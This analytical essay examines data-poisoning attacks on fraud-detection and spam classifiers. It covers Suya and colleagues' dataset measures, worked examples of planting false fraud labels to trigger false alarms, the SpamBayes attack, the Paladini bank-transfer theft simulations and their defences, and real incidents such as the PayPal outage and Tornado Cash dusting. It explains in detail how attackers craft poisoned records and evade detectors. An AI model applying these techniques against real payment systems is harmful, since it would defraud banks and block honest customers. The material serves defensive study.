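F-Secure argues that simple models are more vulnerable to availability attacks and complex ones to integrity attacks. Its evidence is a demonstration by Marchal on 200 points in two classes. Each point had only two features so that he could plot the results. He trained an SVM with a curved boundary on these points, then placed a poisoned point at random and moved it by gradient ascent. That point bent the boundary nearby but hardly affected accuracy. Adding more lowered the SVM's accuracy from 95% to 81.5%. The same kind of attack on logistic regression, a simpler model, cut accuracy from 91.5% to 53%, which is little better than guessing if the classes are equal in size.

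Marchal attributes the difference to capacity, or how complicated a boundary the model can draw. Logistic regression can draw only a straight line, so enough poison on one side tilts the boundary for every point. The SVM's boundary can bend around false labels and still classify most of the clean points correctly. That flexibility also makes it easier to change how the model classifies one chosen point, which took 12 poisoned points for the SVM and 21 for logistic regression.

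The 200 points are toy data illustrating his online-shop example, not transactions. He doesn't say how many poisoned points caused either fall in accuracy, so the two falls may have come from different numbers of poisoned points.

Later work supports the claim about integrity attacks. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, took 30 public datasets, including one of credit card payments, and inserted up to five exact copies of a chosen record with the wrong label. The study focused on tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models that predict from a supplied set of labelled rows without further training. One copy reversed 53% or 65% of their correct predictions for the chosen records, depending on the model, and hardly changed their performance on other records. CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, changed its prediction as often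 as these models did. The copies almost always changed a random forest's prediction but hardly ever changed logistic regression's.

The claim that a model's simplicity makes it vulnerable to availability attacks is weaker. Suya and colleagues also tested logistic regression, and with 3% poison its error rose by 2.5 points on one dataset and 33.1 on another. The model was the same in both cases, so its simplicity can't explain the difference. The random forests that Timber attacked have far more capacity than a linear model, and they still failed badly on some data.

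Even closely related models can differ in how well they withstand flipped labels. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosted tree model, was far less robust than a standard gradient boosting machine with similar accuracy on clean data. LightGBM, another boosted-tree model, did about as badly as XGBoost. Since all three use boosted trees, a broad category such as "complex" is little help in predicting how robust a model will be.

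Results from 2026 are milder. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared XGBoost with the foundation model TabICL on 24 datasets:

| Data | XGBoost accuracy | TabICL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.2% | 88.8% |
| Hub poisoning (wrong labels on the most central records) | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Boundary poisoning (wrong labels near the class boundary) | 84.0% | 87.7% |

XGBoost lost slightly more under both attacks. But the researchers designed hub poisoning around how foundation models predict, and an attack optimised for XGBoost might well do more damage.

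Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, relabelled malicious network traffic as benign and found little effect on two foundation models at poisoning budgets of up to 10%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2%, with large differences between runs. Their XGBoost results don't show how this poisoning affects boosted trees, because they trained XGBoost on the clean labels as a control.

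To test F-Secure's claim fairly, researchers would need to train logistic regression and boosted trees on the same transactions, give the attacker the same budget against each, and optimise the poison separately for each model. Until someone does that, a bank has no good reason to choose a complex model for protection against availability attacks.

### Which data resist poisoning?

Suya and colleagues found that the four attacks they tried usually did about equally well on any one dataset, but that results differed greatly between datasets. These are their figures for a linear SVM with 3% poison:

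| Dataset | Error on clean data | Added error, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish (animal photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

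The last two columns are based on the clean model's scores. A linear model scores a record by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within the classes. The range of poison is the distance between the lowest and highest scores that a permitted record can have.

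Classes that are far apart and tightly grouped are harder to poison because a small shift in the boundary misclassifies few records. A narrow range of allowed values also makes poisoning harder because no single record can move the boundary very far. In the invented example with the €10,000 payment, a spending limit of €1,000 would have kept the threshold at about €247 instead of €656.

The researchers also prove an upper limit on the damage:

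error after poisoning ≤ L(h_c) + ε · ℓ(R)

L(h_c) is the clean model's average loss on clean data, R is the range of poison, and ℓ(R) is the loss on a record that lies a distance R on the wrong side of the boundary. Training picks the model with the lowest combined loss on the clean and poisoned records, so that loss can't be higher than the clean model's combined loss on the same records. The clean model's loss on the poison is at most ℓ(R) per record, and the error rate can't exceed the loss. The limit can be much higher than the error an actual attack achieves, so it doesn't predict the damage.

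A model with a low error rate on clean data can still be vulnerable to poisoning. Removing the borderline messages from the Enron data cut the clean error to almost zero, but the attack still added 33 percentage points. The Adult dataset had the highest clean error in the table, yet it was among the hardest to poison. Suya and colleagues caution that they have shown a correlation for linear models, not a cause, and that their measures can't quantify the damage from the best possible attack.

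Suya and colleagues didn't test fraud data. Fraudsters try to look like honest customers, so the two classes probably overlap, and payment amounts range from cents to thousands of euros. The overlap and the wide range of amounts would both make a linear fraud classifier easier to poison. Better features might help. In their experiment with images of trucks and ships, features from better-trained networks separated the classes more clearly and reduced the damage from poisoning.

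Poisoning a dataset that counts as resistant here could still cause a bank serious problems. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that in security applications the increase in error relative to the original error may matter more than the increase in percentage points. For the working model in the earlier example of 100,000 payments, an extra 3.2 points of error, as on Adult, would mean 3,200 more mistakes. The model used to catch 800 frauds, so at most 800 of the new mistakes could be missed frauds. At least 2,400 would be false alarms, on top of the existing 990.

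## Why can poisoning cause a surge of false alarms?

Poisoning can cause false alarms or missed fraud, depending largely on which labels the attacker falsifies. If the attacker labels ordinary-looking payments as fraud, the classifier's decision boundary shifts so that some legitimate payments fall on the fraud side, and the bank starts to flag them. Labelling frauds as legitimate shifts the boundary the other way, so the next model mainly misses more fraud.

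The features of the false record matter too. The invented €10,000 payment was falsely labeled as fraud, but it raised the threshold because it was much larger than a typical fraud. An attacker who wants false alarms needs records that resemble everyday purchases but are labeled as fraud. F-Secure picked the class of its poisoned point at random and reported only accuracy, so its results don't show whether the added errors were false alarms or missed fraud.

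### A worked example

In this invented example, a bank trains a classifier on 9,900 legitimate payments and 100 frauds, and gives each payment a score for how unusual it is. Legitimate payments have an average score of 0, and frauds have an average of 10. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier flags every payment that scores above 5, the midpoint between the two averages.

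An attacker now adds 25 payments at 0, the most ordinary value, and gets the bank to label them as fraud. The average value of the payments labelled as fraud falls to (100 × 10 + 25 × 0) ÷ 125 = 8, and the threshold falls to 4. The table shows what each version of the classifier would do with a million new payments a day, 1% of them fraudulent. Its last two rows show the opposite attack, in which the attacker adds typical frauds, at 10, labelled as legitimate.

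| Records added | Threshold | FPR | Recall | False alarms a day | Frauds missed a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.62% | 99.4% | 6,100 | 62 | 62% |
| 25 ordinary payments labelled fraud | 4.00 | 2.28% | 99.9% | 22,500 | 13 | 31% |
| 25 frauds labelled legitimate | 5.01 | 0.61% | 99.4% | 6,000 | 63 | 62% |
| 2,475 frauds labelled legitimate | 6.00 | 0.13% | 97.7% | 1,300 | 228 | 88% |

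The 25 false frauds are 0.25% of the original data, but they nearly quadruple the false alarms. The same number of false labels in the other direction has almost no effect, because 25 records hardly change an average taken over 9,900. To raise the threshold by a full point, the attacker would need 2,475 false legitimate labels, which is 99 times as many and matches the ratio of legitimate payments to frauds in the clean data. Because fraud is rare, false alarms are much easier to cause than missed fraud in a classifier of this kind.

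Recall, the share of fraud the model catches, goes up after the false-alarm attack. A bank that tested the new model only on recall would conclude that it had improved, since it catches about 49 more frauds a day. But it also stops about 16,400 more legitimate payments a day, or more than 300 for each extra fraud it catches.

A real bank would be harder to attack than in this example. The false frauds make up a fifth of all recorded fraud after the attack, and at the volume in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, an attacker would need about 2,700 false fraud labels in a month to reach that share. The FPR also nearly quadruples because the example uses a bell curve, which thins out very quickly far from the average. Payment amounts have longer tails, so a similar shift would probably start from a higher FPR and multiply it by less.

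### Fixed thresholds and fixed numbers of alerts

The attack moved the classifier's threshold but did not change how it ranks payments by suspicion. A payment at 7 still ranks as more suspicious than a payment at 3. If the bank moves the threshold back to 5, the error rates return to exactly what they were before the attack, even though the false records are still in the training data.

Banks that flag a fixed number of payments each day might avoid the surge without noticing the attack. Suppose a bank flags the 16,100 highest-scoring payments each day, about as many as the clean model flags with a threshold of 5. The poisoned model ranks payments in the same order, so the bank flags the same ones. The drawback of this policy is that the number of alerts stays the same even on days with unusually little or unusually much fraud.

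Resetting the threshold works only if the bank has clean records to set it with. Suppose the bank uses the poisoned records to pick a threshold that catches 95% of recorded fraud. A fifth of the recorded frauds are actually ordinary payments at 0, so the old threshold of 5 catches only about 80% of the total. To reach 95%, the bank would have to lower the threshold to 0 to catch the false frauds as well. It would then flag half of all honest payments, which would do far more harm than the original attack.

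A false-alarm surge can also cause missed fraud when investigators have limited time. Suppose they can review 16,100 alerts a day, and the poisoned model with its threshold of 4 sends them about 32,500. If they take alerts in order of arrival, they review about half and find roughly 4,900 of the day's 10,000 frauds, compared with more than 9,900 with the clean model. Measured recall is still 99.9%, because it includes frauds that the classifier flagged but nobody reviewed.

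Investigators who start with the highest scores would still reach the same 16,100 payments as before, because the extra alerts would be at the bottom of the queue. This ordering helps only where an alert leads to a review. If the bank declines flagged payments automatically, the extra alerts would block customers' payments however low they rank.

### When the ranking changes

Poisoning can also change the order in which a classifier ranks payments, and then no threshold restores the old performance. We can see this by adding a second feature to the invented example, such as the number of items in the basket. Honest payments and frauds both average 0 on this feature, again with a standard deviation of 2, and it is unrelated to the first feature. The clean model doesn't use it because it doesn't help separate the classes.

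The attacker adds 25 payments labelled as fraud, each at 0 on the first feature and 30 on the second. The average recorded fraud is now 8 on the first feature and 6 on the second. The model flags any payment closer to this average than to the average legitimate payment, which amounts to scoring each payment as follows:

score = 0.8 × first feature + 0.6 × second feature

and flagging scores above 5. Honest payments still average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, but real frauds now average 8 instead of 10. The two groups overlap more, and some honest customers with full baskets outrank real fraudsters.

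Records at 30 would be easy to spot because they lie 15 standard deviations from the average. But 75 false frauds at 10 would change the ranking in the same way and look less strange.

The bank can respond to the damaged ranking in several ways:

| Model and policy | Threshold | False alarms a day | Frauds missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 5.0 | 6,100 | 62 |
| Poisoned, threshold midway between the averages | 5.0 | 6,100 | 668 |
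| Poisoned, same number of alerts as the clean model | 4.9 | 6,700 | 630 |
| Poisoned, same recall as the clean model | 3.0 | 66,100 | 62 |

If the bank keeps the number of alerts fixed, honest customers will hardly notice, but about ten times as much fraud gets through. If it keeps recall at its old level, it flags almost eleven times as many honest payments. The training data and the ranking are the same in both cases, and only the bank's policy determines whether the damage appears as false alarms or missed fraud. An experiment that reports errors at a single threshold can therefore miss most of the harm.

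Decision trees would probably react differently, because they sort payments into groups and score each group by its share of fraud labels, rather than comparing payments with class averages. Suppose the bank balances its data as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues do, so that each tree learns from all 125 recorded frauds and a sample of 125 legitimate payments. The attacker makes the 25 false frauds resemble one kind of purchase that accounts for 4% of honest payments, so the sample contains about five honest examples of it. If the tree keeps these 30 records in one group, its score is 25/30, or 83%. A bank with a threshold of 0.8 would then stop every purchase of that kind, and its FPR would rise by about four percentage points.

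Other customers would notice nothing. If the attacker instead spread the 25 records evenly over all kinds of honest spending, a typical group would score about 25 out of 150, or 17%, which is far too low to trigger an alert. A deeper tree might also separate the false frauds from the honest purchases by some small difference between them. A small attack on a tree model therefore seems more likely to block particular kinds of payment than to raise everyone's fraud scores. Blocking a single kind of purchase is a borderline availability attack, although declining 4% of honest payments would affect many customers.

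### The SpamBayes attack

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues carried out the classic demonstration of a false-alarm attack on SpamBayes, the spam filter described earlier. It shows most of the effects from the invented examples in a real program.

SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 and 1:

score = s ÷ (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value. To judge a new message, the filter combines the scores of at most 150 of its words, choosing those furthest from the neutral score of 0.5.

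In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, a fairly rare word that appears in ten legitimate messages and one spam message has a raw score of 0.09, which makes it good evidence that a message is legitimate. Adding 101 attack messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.91, which makes it equally good evidence of spam. The same attack moves the score of a very common word, which appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack therefore works mainly by changing the scores of less common words, and a dictionary contains tens of thousands of them.

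Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write the body of each message but not its headers. The most effective practical version of the attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings in real mail.

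The attack barely changed how the filter handled spam, so a test using only spam would have revealed almost nothing wrong, as in the worked example.

The 1% figure understates how much the attacker contributed, though, because each attack message was very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, those in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An attacker can't enlarge a payment record in this way because it has a fixed number of features.

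SpamBayes also has an "unsure" label, which is something like a bank's review queue. It marks messages that score up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and those in between as unsure. Nelson and colleagues count an unsure label on a legitimate message as nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to check those messages by hand, and a filter that marked everything unsure would save no time.

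They also tried to repair the filter by resetting its thresholds. They reasoned that the attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so the ranking might survive. They trained the filter on half of the messages, scored the other half, and set the two thresholds according to the errors they found. Afterwards the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack was only 1% of the training set. The attack had probably damaged the ranking as well as shifting the scores, although how the researchers set the thresholds may explain some of the failure. They said they were still testing other choices.

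Earlier work had found a similar effect with less deliberate poisoning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, legitimate mail rose from about a sixth to a third of the messages marked as spam. Because the test spam also contained the added words, these results combine the effects of poisoning and evasion.

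Nelson and colleagues also describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that automatically generates rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker first uses a computer in ways that make Autograph flag it as suspicious. The same computer then sends traffic that looks legitimate, from which Autograph generates rules that block honest users. A rough equivalent in payments would be to make several weeks of ordinary purchases on a card and then report the card stolen.

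### Real false alarms and what they cost

Three incidents that did not involve poisoned training data give some idea of what happens when a financial system blocks many honest users at once.

In late August 2025, PayPal's fraud filter failed, and unchecked direct debits went to banks along with legitimate ones. heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect* reports that German banks' anti-fraud systems reacted by stopping all PayPal transactions. According to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*, PayPal later blamed a "human programming error" in an update. PayPal said that fewer than 5% of its roughly 30 million active users in Germany had problems, which could mean up to 1.5 million people.

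The amount of money involved is less certain. BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* cites a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that banks blocked about €10 billion. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters story, cites an anonymous banking source who gave only a range. The total doesn't measure false alarms, because the German savings banks' association confirmed to the BBC that some of the direct debits were unauthorised.

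The effects went beyond the declined payments. The retail group Otto temporarily stopped accepting PayPal, which handles almost 30% of German online sales by value. The savings banks' payment processor checked individual payments by hand to avoid booking them twice. PayPal promised full refunds for legitimate merchant transactions, but a trade association said merchants would not get their money back automatically. More than a week later, PayPal was still correcting customers' balances. Luxembourg's financial regulator, which supervises PayPal in Europe, nevertheless did not consider the disruption serious enough to intervene.

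The failure began when a filter let suspicious payments through. On its own, this would have led to missed fraud, but the banks' systems responded by blocking many payments. When several companies screen the same payments, an error in one direction at one company can cause the opposite error at another.

The Nation's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday to ease account freeze* (2025) reports that Thai police and banks suspended more innocent people's accounts because they widened their search for stolen money. They were tracing the money through mule accounts, which criminals use to receive money and pass it on, and they extended the tracing to more of the accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025) gives an average of 10,000 suspicious accounts a week in September 2025. That count includes criminals'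 accounts, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) puts the number of innocent people affected in the thousands.

Correcting the mistakes was slow at first. The authorities could immediately resolve only 11 of 100 complaints to a government hotline because they had little capacity to verify accounts. Some customers waited 72 hours or more. The Bank of Thailand then introduced three rounds of checks a day and aimed to release innocent holders' accounts within a few hours to a day. According to The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025), the checks covered whether an account's activity was normal and whether its holder was on a watchlist.

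People whose accounts had not been frozen also changed their behaviour. The Phuket News' *Lawmakers aim to end wrongful bank account freezes* (2025) shows a Bangkok stallholder with a "cash only" sign, although Khaosod English found market vendors elsewhere who still took QR payments because most of their customers no longer carried cash. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the bank attributed that September's unusually high withdrawals to fear of the freezes. Payment habits were back to normal by October. A count of blocked accounts would therefore understate the harm from the freezes, and an attacker who wanted to damage trust in a payment system might not need to block many accounts.

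The blocking of cryptocurrency wallets in August 2022 comes closer to an attack. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. After the United States imposed sanctions on it on 8 August, someone used it to send small unrequested sums to other people's wallets, a practice called dusting. The lending platform Aave screened wallets with data from the compliance firm TRM Labs, and Aave's website locked out some of the recipients. CryptoSlate's *Aave confirms TRM Labs API blocked “dusted” Ethereum wallets* gives the amount as 0.1 ether per wallet, and BeInCrypto cites the security firm PeckShield's count of more than 600 affected wallets.

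Aave at first seemed to blame TRM Labs' list. It later said the data were correct but its own website had applied them wrongly, according to Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’*. TRM Labs says that it doesn't block anyone itself and that its customers choose which risk levels to block. It also says that blocking any wallet that had dealt with a sanctioned address caused no trouble until people began dusting. The following month, the US Treasury published guidance on reporting such unrequested payments, which the law firm Willkie (2022) describes.

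The dusting attack worked because anyone can send money to a wallet without its owner's consent, and the screening rule treated receiving the money as a sign of guilt. It wasn't data poisoning, because no model learned from the dusted wallets, or evasion, because the sender was getting other people blocked. A fraud classifier could have the same weakness as the screening rule if one of its features is the history of the people who have paid an account. An attacker could then trigger false alarms against chosen victims without waiting for the bank to retrain the classifier.

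Aave restored access once it had corrected its screening. A bank with a poisoned classifier might need longer, because it would have to find the false records and retrain without labels for the legitimate payments the classifier had blocked.

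## What have experiments on fraud data shown?

Paladini and colleagues experimented on real bank transfers and measured the damage in stolen money, because their attacker wants thefts to go through. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) poisoned an insurance-claims classifier and report a rise in false alarms in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, but their figures contradict one another.

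### The Milan data and detectors

Paladini and colleagues used two sets of anonymised transfers from one Italian bank. The later set runs from October 2014 to February 2015 and contains about 471,000 legitimate transfers by some 58,500 customers. Experts had checked these transfers by hand. The researchers had only 627 real fraudulent transfers, so they generated about 4,200 more using a procedure that banking experts had validated. This brought fraud to about 1% of the data, with roughly one in eight of the fraudulent transfers being real.

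They built six detectors on this data: a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a small neural network, a random forest, an XGBoost model, and a combination of the random forest and an autoencoder, which they call active learning. An autoencoder is a network that, in this case, learns to reproduce normal payments and reproduces unusual ones poorly.

They chose the settings using a score that weighs one missed fraud about as heavily as a hundred false alarms. Before any attack, all six detectors caught more than 90% of fraud. But their false positive rates ranged from 4.4% to 9.4%, and at least 78% of the transfers each detector flagged were legitimate.

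### The attack, step by step

In each simulation, the attacker has infected the devices of thirty customers and can watch their transfers and send new ones in their names. The attacker studies when and how much each victim usually pays, then drafts transfers that fit the pattern. A substitute model scores the drafts. If it flags one as suspicious, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up once the sum is too small to be worth stealing.

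Drafts that pass go to the bank. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank puts the account on hold and the attacker loses that victim. If the detector accepts it, the transfer enters the bank's data as legitimate, and the bank trains its next model on it a week or two later. The attacker then starts again with larger sums. This continues for two months.

An attacker with no knowledge of the bank's system uses an XGBoost substitute trained on the bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013, which are older. An attacker with partial knowledge also knows the detector's features and how often the bank retrains it. An attacker with full knowledge has an exact copy of the detector. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that using data from the same bank for both the substitute and the detector makes the two more alike than they otherwise might be.

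The simulations covered a cautious, a medium and a greedy strategy, and each was run three times. The table shows the stolen sums, averaged over the three strategies, for a bank that retrains its classifier every two weeks.

| Detector | FPR before the attack | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, partial knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 |
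| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 |
| Linear SVM | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 |

Attackers with limited knowledge took between €41,995 and €388,342 per strategy. The highest sum overall was €1,029,231, which a greedy attacker with full knowledge took from customers of the bank using the SVM.

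In the limited-knowledge attacks, the attacker's substitute detector rejected about nine in ten draft transfers, and the bank's detector still caught between 17% and 51% of those the attacker sent. By the end, the bank had put between 53% and 91% of the victims' accounts on hold. The attackers profited because they could keep robbing the remaining victims and because the median time to a detection was as long as 16 days. When the attacker had full knowledge, the bank put no victim's account on hold, because every transfer had already passed an exact copy of its detector.

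Paladini and colleagues conclude that stealing money is easier when the detector is a logistic regression, neural network or SVM than when it is one of the other models. Their table suggests that differences in FPR may explain this instead. When the attacker had no knowledge, the lower a detector's FPR, the more money the attacker stole, and this held across all six detectors. Less was stolen with the random forest than with the SVM, for example, but the random forest also stopped many more honest transfers. Until someone sets all six to the same FPR and repeats the attack, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the type of model.

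Paladini and colleagues give FPRs for the clean detectors and for the ones they later defended, but not for the detectors after poisoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether false alarms surged. Frauds labelled as legitimate would probably lower the FPR slightly, as in the earlier worked example.

### How much of the theft comes from poisoning?

Very few poisoned records entered the training data. The reported poisoning rates and the size of the dataset imply that the bank accepted roughly 55 to 114 fraudulent transfers from attackers with limited knowledge, and 99 to 203 from those with full knowledge. The highest figure is about 0.04% of all records. In the earlier worked example, a larger share (25 frauds labelled legitimate among 10,000 records, or 0.25%) hardly moved the threshold.

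The sums stolen still grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week for attackers with limited knowledge. Retraining on poisoned data may be one reason, but the attacker also plans to try to steal a larger sum each time, regardless of what the bank's model has learned.

A successful theft could also make later ones harder to detect by changing the victim's payment history. All six detectors use features such as the average amount a customer has sent to a given country over the past fortnight. Once the bank accepts a large theft as legitimate, the payment is included in that average, and the next theft stands out less. This would happen even if the bank never retrained its detector.

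To separate these effects, the researchers would need to run the same attack against a bank that leaves the thief's transfers out of its training data, which they did not do in any of their four experiments. They did compare weekly with two-weekly retraining, and found no substantial difference for most detectors. But when the attacker had full knowledge, weekly retraining almost doubled the losses with the neural network, to between €728,843 and €913,697. So retraining probably helped the thief in some cases, but the stolen totals combine the effects of evasion and poisoning.

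### Training on artificial frauds

The defence trains the detector on imitations of careful thefts before real ones happen. The bank first trains a provisional model in the usual way, then turns random legitimate transfers from the latest period into imitation thefts. It keeps the amount and time, which a careful thief would copy, but changes the recipient's account, the internet connection and the session, which a thief working from another device can't easily match.

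In the paper's example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount, at the same second, to a Spanish account over a different network. If the provisional model classifies the altered transfer as legitimate, the altered version is labelled as fraud and replaces the original in the training data. The bank trains its final model on the modified data and repeats the process at every retraining.

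The best share of artificial frauds varied from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the SVM. The researchers found it by measuring errors on thefts from their own full-knowledge attacks, and ruled out settings that more than doubled false positives. A real bank would not have a sample of the attack it was about to face, so it might choose a less effective setting.

The next table gives the average change in money stolen. Its last column covers two outlier filters that Paladini and colleagues tested for comparison, one based on distances between records and the other on an autoencoder.

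| Detector | Artificial frauds, no knowledge | Artificial frauds, partial knowledge | Artificial frauds, full knowledge | Outlier filters, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% | −8% to +30% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% | −32% to +46% |
| Linear SVM | −91% | −86% | −73% | −19% to +26% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% | −15% to +13% |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% | −15% to +39% |
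| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% | −27% to +17% |

The defence helped XGBoost most. Attackers with limited knowledge took at least €117,000 from customers under every strategy when XGBoost had no defence, but at most €3,270 when it did, and in four of the six settings they then took nothing.

The defence helped active learning least. A cautious attacker with no knowledge stole €46,622 from customers without the defence and €61,491 with it, an increase of 31.89%. The paper's introduction lists this figure as the smallest decrease, but the results table shows an increase. Losses in the other five limited-knowledge settings fell by between 13% and 71%.

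The outlier filters did not help consistently, because the thefts imitate the victim's own payments and so aren't outliers. Their results, in the last column, swing from −32% to +46%, which Paladini and colleagues attribute to the chance selection of victims in each simulation. If chance can produce swings that large, it could also explain active learning's reductions of 6% and 24%. The neural network's 35% is borderline, while the large reductions for XGBoost, the random forest and the SVM are well outside that range.

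They also tried a standard form of adversarial training from image recognition, which they could apply only to the neural network. The amount stolen rose by 13% when the attacker had no knowledge and fell by 4% and 6% in the other two cases, so this method had no clear effect either.

Paladini and colleagues' own defence works mostly by catching the attacker's first transfers, so the attacker loses that victim. They acknowledge that it is better at stopping this initial evasion than the poisoning that follows. When a greedy attacker with partial knowledge faced the defended SVM, total theft fell by 68%, but the weekly growth in theft rose from 83% to 256%. They leave for future work attacks designed to beat the defence, although their full-knowledge attacker does test each transfer on a copy of the defended model.

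### What the defence costs honest customers

Each artificial fraud in this scheme has the amount and timing of an honest transfer but is labeled as fraud. An attacker who wanted to cause false alarms would try to plant very similar records. The model can still use recipients and connections to tell the artificial frauds from honest transfers. But honest customers also pay new people or use a different device, and a model trained on these records will rate some of those customers as more likely to be thieves.

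According to the paper's introduction, false positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the model, but the tables don't give a figure for each detector. An FPR of 5%, for example, would rise to between about 5.7% and 9.1%. With about 168,000 legitimate transfers in the two months of test data, that would mean roughly 1,100 to 7,000 more false alarms.

A bank would have to weigh the defence's false alarms against the thefts it prevents. With XGBoost and an attacker who knows nothing, the defence saved about €185,000 in two months. But when nobody is attacking, it still raises false alarms and saves nothing. The experiment also doesn't compare the defence with lowering the undefended detector's threshold until it produces the same number of false alarms. That comparison matters because the detectors with higher false-positive rates were already losing less money.

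The defence is of little use against an availability attack. It trains the model to flag more transfers that resemble honest ones, and an attacker who plants false fraud labels also wants the model to flag too many. The defence and the attack together could produce more false alarms than either alone, though nobody seems to have tested the combination.

### Other attacks from Milan

A thief could take more than the 2023 figures show. In *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a master's thesis from 2021–22, Ventura strengthened an earlier attack by Monti, a co-author of the 2023 article. Ventura combined several models into one substitute detector and based the false transfers on a statistical analysis of each victim's past payments. The attack targeted eight detectors, including the boosted-tree models LightGBM and CatBoost.

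In Ventura's experiments, an attacker with full knowledge and a cautious strategy stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from only 15 victims through transfers to Italian accounts. Monti's attack had taken up to €750,000 from 30 victims. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in far less, between about €70,000 and €175,000. When the attacker had partial knowledge, the bank detected the attack on at most half of the victims, while the detection rate in Monti's work was always above 58%.

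Ventura also compared two ways of stealing more over time. Raising only the amount of each transfer worked well, especially when the bank retrained its classifier every two weeks. Increasing the number of transfers was harder and attracted more attention.

*AdvBench*, a 2022–23 thesis by Biarese, compared methods of designing the transfers. Some follow the gradient of a substitute model, as in the poisoning methods described earlier, while others use only the substitute's decisions. Attackers using the gradient methods stole far less in total unless they had full knowledge, although the transfers they did send were harder to detect. Biarese attributes the lower total to the less accurate substitute used in the gradient attacks. This supports the earlier doubt about whether poison designed on one kind of model works against a bank's tree-based models.

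Both theses measure success in money, like the 2023 article, and neither compares defences.

### The insurance-claims preprint

Kure and colleagues come closer to testing an availability attack. They trained a random forest on an insurance dataset of one million claims, then flipped 5% of the labels at random and retrained it. They report that accuracy fell by 22 percentage points and that the false-positive rate rose more than fivefold.

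| Measure | Clean labels | Poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 74.5% |
| Recall | 88% | 47% |
| Precision | 79% | 38% |
| FPR | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of fraud implied by accuracy, recall and FPR | 20% | 45% |
| Share of fraud implied by precision, recall and FPR | 2.1% | 3.5% |

The last two rows, which are not in the preprint, follow from the definitions of the measures. If π is the share of claims that are fraudulent,

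accuracy = π · recall + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR)

The poisoned model correctly classifies 47% of frauds and 97.2% of legitimate claims. With those rates, an overall accuracy of 74.5% would require a test set in which 45% of claims were fraudulent, but the reported precision would require only about 3.5%. These figures can't all describe the same claims, and the clean model's figures conflict in the same way. The error margins that Kure and colleagues give are far too small to explain the gap.

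The accuracy figures are the most likely to be wrong, because the two fraud shares implied by precision are at least close to each other. If 3% of the claims were fraudulent, the reported recall and FPR would give an accuracy of about 99.2% before the attack and 95.7% after it, a loss of 3.5 points instead of 22.

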